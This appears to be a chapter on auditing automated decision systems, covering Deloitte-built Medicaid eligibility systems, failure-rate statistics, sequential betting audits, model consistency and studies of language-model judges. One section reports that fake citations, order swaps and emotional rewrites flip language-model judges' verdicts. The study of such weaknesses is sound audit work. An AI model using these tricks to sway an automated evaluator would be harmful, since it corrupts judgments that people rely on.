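The consulting firm Deloitte has contracts in at least 25 American states to build or run computer systems that control access to benefits such as Medicaid. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, published in July 2026, presents an investigation of these systems by the news organisation KFF Health News.

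Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory arthritis, applied in August 2025 for a Michigan program that covers disabled people who work. Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled applicants. The state refused her in September, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. It approved her in January 2026 after months of appeals.

The reversal is good evidence that the refusal was wrong, but it does not show the cause. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks the system failed to register Noon's disability even though the state already had the information. Deloitte and Michigan declined to answer detailed questions about the case. Confirming Kolosova's explanation would require checking the system's record for Noon and running her application again.

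Deloitte says it found no anomalies "causing routine denials" to disabled people, and Michigan says it knows of no "widespread or systemic issues". Both statements are about how often wrongful refusals happen, so a single one contradicts neither. Kolosova's organisation gets perhaps two or three calls a month about refusals under the same scheme. That count leaves out people who gave up without calling and may include people who were not eligible.

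Enrolment in the Michigan category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over about four years. A mental health advocate considers this unusual because people generally leave the category only when they die or recover. The state attributes the fall to several factors, including renewals after the pandemic and moves to other types of coverage. Reviewing a random sample of refused applications would be a better way than enrolment figures to estimate how many refusals were wrong.

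In 2024, a federal judge ruled for Medicaid beneficiaries who had sued Tennessee, alleging that its Deloitte-built system did not reliably check several categories of eligibility for disabled people. Deloitte was not a defendant. Texas confirmed that it had wrongly enrolled Lilly Livingston, who has Down syndrome, in a limited women's health program, but denied that she had lost Medicaid coverage. Her lawyer says she had. Dated records of her coverage could settle the dispute.

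### Existence and frequency

One failure disproves a claim that a system never fails. An auditor who wants to know how often it fails has to sample cases at random from the population that matters, or identify what causes the failure and count the people it affects.

The hit rate of a guided search, such as the one Aequitas uses, can't replace either method, because the search is designed to find failures. Even the failure rate across all possible combinations of traits doesn't describe real applicants, because they aren't spread evenly over those combinations.

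A counterexample can still lead to a useful error rate. Jacobs's case revealed one person in the wrong group. After Fries identified the missing diabetes items, he could estimate that they affected 19% of the program's roughly 8,000 participants, or about 1,500 people. When the cause is unknown, a decision tree like those for the tax software can suggest which conditions to count.

A random sample is also informative when it contains no failures. In the earlier benefits example, 3,000 passes limited the failure rate to about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.1%, each case would have a 99.9% chance of passing, and the chance that all 3,000 passed would be

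0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The higher a system's failure rate, the less likely it is to get through n test cases without a failure. If it does, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

This limit applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. The 3,000 cases in that example were random combinations of answers on a form, so they provide little evidence about the people who actually apply. Even if they had been real applications from last year, the result might not hold after a change in the law.

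The limit is also much weaker for small groups. If 1% of applicants have cerebral palsy, the sample will contain about 30 of them. Even if all 30 pass, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. An auditor worried about this group should draw a separate random sample from it.

Failures differ in severity, so a failure rate does not measure harm. A fault that takes one hour of care a week from 1% of participants may do less harm than one that takes 24 hours a week from 0.1%.

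### Choosing cases as the results come in

Auditors can't always run 3,000 tests. If an expert has to review every output, they may test only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each one based on earlier results and stopping when they think they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* why ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this. If an auditor recalculates a p-value after every case and can keep going indefinitely, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 even if the system has no fault.

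Their method treats the audit as a series of bets against the system. Suppose its developer claims at least 90% accuracy in every group that makes up 5% or more of cases. The auditor starts with $1 and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a group that seems likely to do badly, using everything learned so far.
2. Draw a random case from that group and score the output as right or wrong.
3. Multiply the money by the probability of that score at a lower accuracy, such as 60%, divided by its probability at 90%.

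A wrong output multiplies the auditor's money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a right one multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If the true accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, so the auditor can't expect a profit. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor can expect a loss.

If the developer's claim is true, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however the auditor chooses groups or decides when to stop. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim at the usual 5% level. In this invented audit, the auditor reaches $20 on the tenth case.

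| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Money | $0.67 | $2.67 | $1.78 | $1.19 | $4.74 | $3.16 | $12.64 | $8.43 | $5.62 | $22.47 |

When nobody knows the right outputs, the auditor could instead check whether each pair of cases satisfies a relation. The developer would then claim that at least 90% of pairs pass in every sizeable group. The auditor wouldn't need betting to test a claim that all pairs pass, because one confirmed violation disproves it.

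The auditor may choose any group but must draw cases from it at random. Four hand-picked failures would show that the system can fail, but not that its accuracy in the group is below 90%. The method does not estimate average performance either, because the auditor seeks out weak groups.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model system that read clinical notes and extracted information about patients' lives, such as whether they had stable housing. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to test the weak ones more often. In simulations with a different dataset, an auditor that was given the location of the weakness needed only about 15 to 25 cases to prove it.

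An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues have a second test, which checks whether the auditor's strategy will eventually settle on failing groups. No valid version of this test can be informative until the auditor has used up a number of cases fixed in advance. A pass shows that this auditor's strategy did not work, and it is evidence that the system has no weak groups only if the strategy would find them if they existed. In the simulations, less capable auditors often passed systems in which the researchers had created a weakness.

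### Do inconsistent systems make more mistakes?

Some of the earlier evidence supports using the number of inconsistencies to choose between systems. Larger inconsistencies in probabilities went with larger errors, and SANE's tests of faithfulness graders ranked models in much the same order as human labels did.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found the opposite pattern with a different measure. They asked ten language models to produce something with a stated property, then asked each model whether its output had that property. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer the new question. Together, the tests covered 491 concepts.

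They then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in realistic medical cases. After they adjusted for the models' medical exam scores, more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. On a consistency scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This pattern appeared only in comparisons between models. A model's consistency on a medical concept did not predict how often it got that concept wrong. With only ten models, another difference between them could explain the result, and Mancoridis and Hitzig stress that their study can't establish a cause. Their collection of known mistakes also does not represent all the errors a model might make in use.

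The result became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the 12 tests, but leaving out most of the others individually had little effect. In that one test, a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. The model counts as consistent if it endorses its incomplete explanation. The medical mistakes included similar omissions, such as broadly correct advice that left out safety warnings.

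The conflict with the earlier results may come from differences in what the tests measure. If a set of probabilities violates Bayes' rule, at least one of them must be wrong. But a model that approves whatever it has written can score well on self-consistency without being right. Before choosing the system with fewer inconsistencies, a developer should compare both systems on at least some cases with independently confirmed answers.

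### Does a flip belong to the judge or to the case?

If an edit flips a system's verdict, the cause may be a weakness in the system or something unusual about the case. An auditor can learn more by giving the original and edited versions to other systems.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested fifteen models as judges of which of two answers is better. Eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, and seven were ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The researchers created 13,251 altered requests by, for example, swapping the answers, adding a fake citation or rewriting an answer in an emotional tone. To allow for the noise floor, they took the share of verdicts that changed after an alteration and subtracted the share that changed when they repeated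 the original request.

The type of judge affected which edits biased its verdicts. Swapping the answers biased all eight typed decision models but none of the 2026 language models. Adding a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of verdicts beyond chance for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 26% and 27% for two typed decision models built from it. The case was the same, so the difference must come from the judges or from how the researchers queried them.

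The typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to flip on the same requests. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how likely each request was to cause a flip, and the estimates for the two kinds of judge had a correlation of 0.95. Differences between requests accounted for about 40% of the variation in flips. For the emotional rewrites, they accounted for 90% of the variation among the language models, so some rewrites flipped almost all of these models and others almost none.

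Uncertainty explains part of why verdicts change. In most of the tests, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given a probability below 60%, compared with 3% of those above 90%. But adding fake citations to the better answer, or rewriting it in an emotional tone, flipped even confident verdicts. The emotional rewrites reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

A rewrite that flips nearly every judge's verdict may expose a weakness the judges share, or it may have made the answer less clear as well as more emotional. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same answers could distinguish these explanations. An auditor should therefore reread a pair that flips many systems' verdicts, but should not dismiss it as a false alarm just because the systems agree.

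### Repairing the fault and testing again

Arkansas agreed to restore Jacobs's hours, but this corrected only one case. More than a year later, a state official believed that the program still did not count diabetes. Other people with similar assessments would each have needed a lawyer and a recalculation.

A developer can make the same mistake in code. In the earlier example of shrinking a counterexample, a bail program's table of points stopped at two missed court dates, so a defendant with three got no points. Adding a row for three would remove the original counterexample, but a defendant with four would still get no points. Changing the last row to "two or more" would fix the cause.

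Telling a language model to avoid a bias may not be enough to remove it. Every request in the study by Lukassen and colleagues included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, yet the order still biased all the typed decision models. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the effect. If a model gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60% whichever order the user chose. This doubles the number of requests, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

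A successful repair may leave other faults in place. In 2024, advocates complained that Michigan's system was automatically enrolling disabled people in a scheme that covers only family planning and sexual health. A change in January 2025 stopped the system from approving people for that scheme before it had considered all other types of coverage. The state said the change was not a correction of system errors. Noon's refusal came eight months later, apparently for a different reason.

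Replacing the whole system can also cause new problems. In 2019, Arkansas introduced a different method that classified 30% of the people in the program as ineligible for any care, according to De Liban's account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. That figure alone doesn't prove that the method was wrong, but a trial on existing files would have revealed the change before anyone lost care.

After a repair, the auditor should therefore run several tests:

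1. Run the original counterexample again, with repeated runs if the verdicts vary.
2. Test similar cases, including some confirmed failures that the auditor has not shown to the developer. This helps reveal whether the developer has fixed the cause or only the reported cases.
3. Repeat the tests of every relation, including those the old version passed. In the 2023 repair experiment, making GPT-4's answers to opposite questions add up did not make its other probabilities consistent.
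4. Run the old and new versions on the same real files, then review the verdicts that changed.
5. Test a fresh random sample to estimate or limit the new failure rate.

Correcting the program does not compensate people for past errors. In internal emails about the cerebral palsy error, some Arkansas officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. Another official replied that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do". If the agency has kept old assessments and program versions, it can work out who lost hours and for how long.

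### When an audit meets its standard

Auditors often follow a published standard, but following it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the failures they find. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, which examines software that analyses DNA for American criminal cases. The software compares a suspect's DNA with a crime-scene sample that may contain DNA from several people. It returns a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the suspect contributed to the sample.

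A laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases. The ASB 018 standard sets requirements for these tests, and judges may treat compliance as a sign that the results are reliable. Jin and colleagues examined five reports on how laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland had tested STRmix, one of the two leading programs. They concluded that all five could count as compliant.

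One stated purpose of the standard is to find the limits within which a laboratory can rely on the software. None of the five reports ruled out any type of DNA sample because of the failures it recorded. In the Maryland laboratory's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated beforehand what rates would be unacceptable. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

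In two federal cases, judges excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested successfully. If a laboratory records failures but sets no limits, a judge has less reason to exclude similar evidence.

The tests also left out some of the human decisions that affect the result. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed DNA to the sample. Two of the reports described tests that used the true number instead. In another report, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the wrong results involved these underestimates. Tests that use the true number can't show how well the software works when an analyst's estimate is wrong.

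Jin and colleagues read unclear requirements in the way most favourable to the laboratories, so an official assessor might not have accepted all five reports. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only the Maryland one included a claim of compliance with it. Five reports is a small sample, since the makers of STRmix say 91 American laboratories use it. The study therefore shows what the standard could allow, but not how common such audits are.

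Under the standard, laboratories are to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, which they can do without setting a limit. Someone commissioning an audit of a judgment system can avoid this by deciding in advance which failures would restrict the system's use. For example, a state could require nurses to set the care hours of everyone with cerebral palsy until the program passes a new test for that group.

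The audit also has to cover the people who enter the data. The Arkansas program could have applied its algorithm correctly and still given the amputee too few hours of care, because the assessor had recorded no foot problems.
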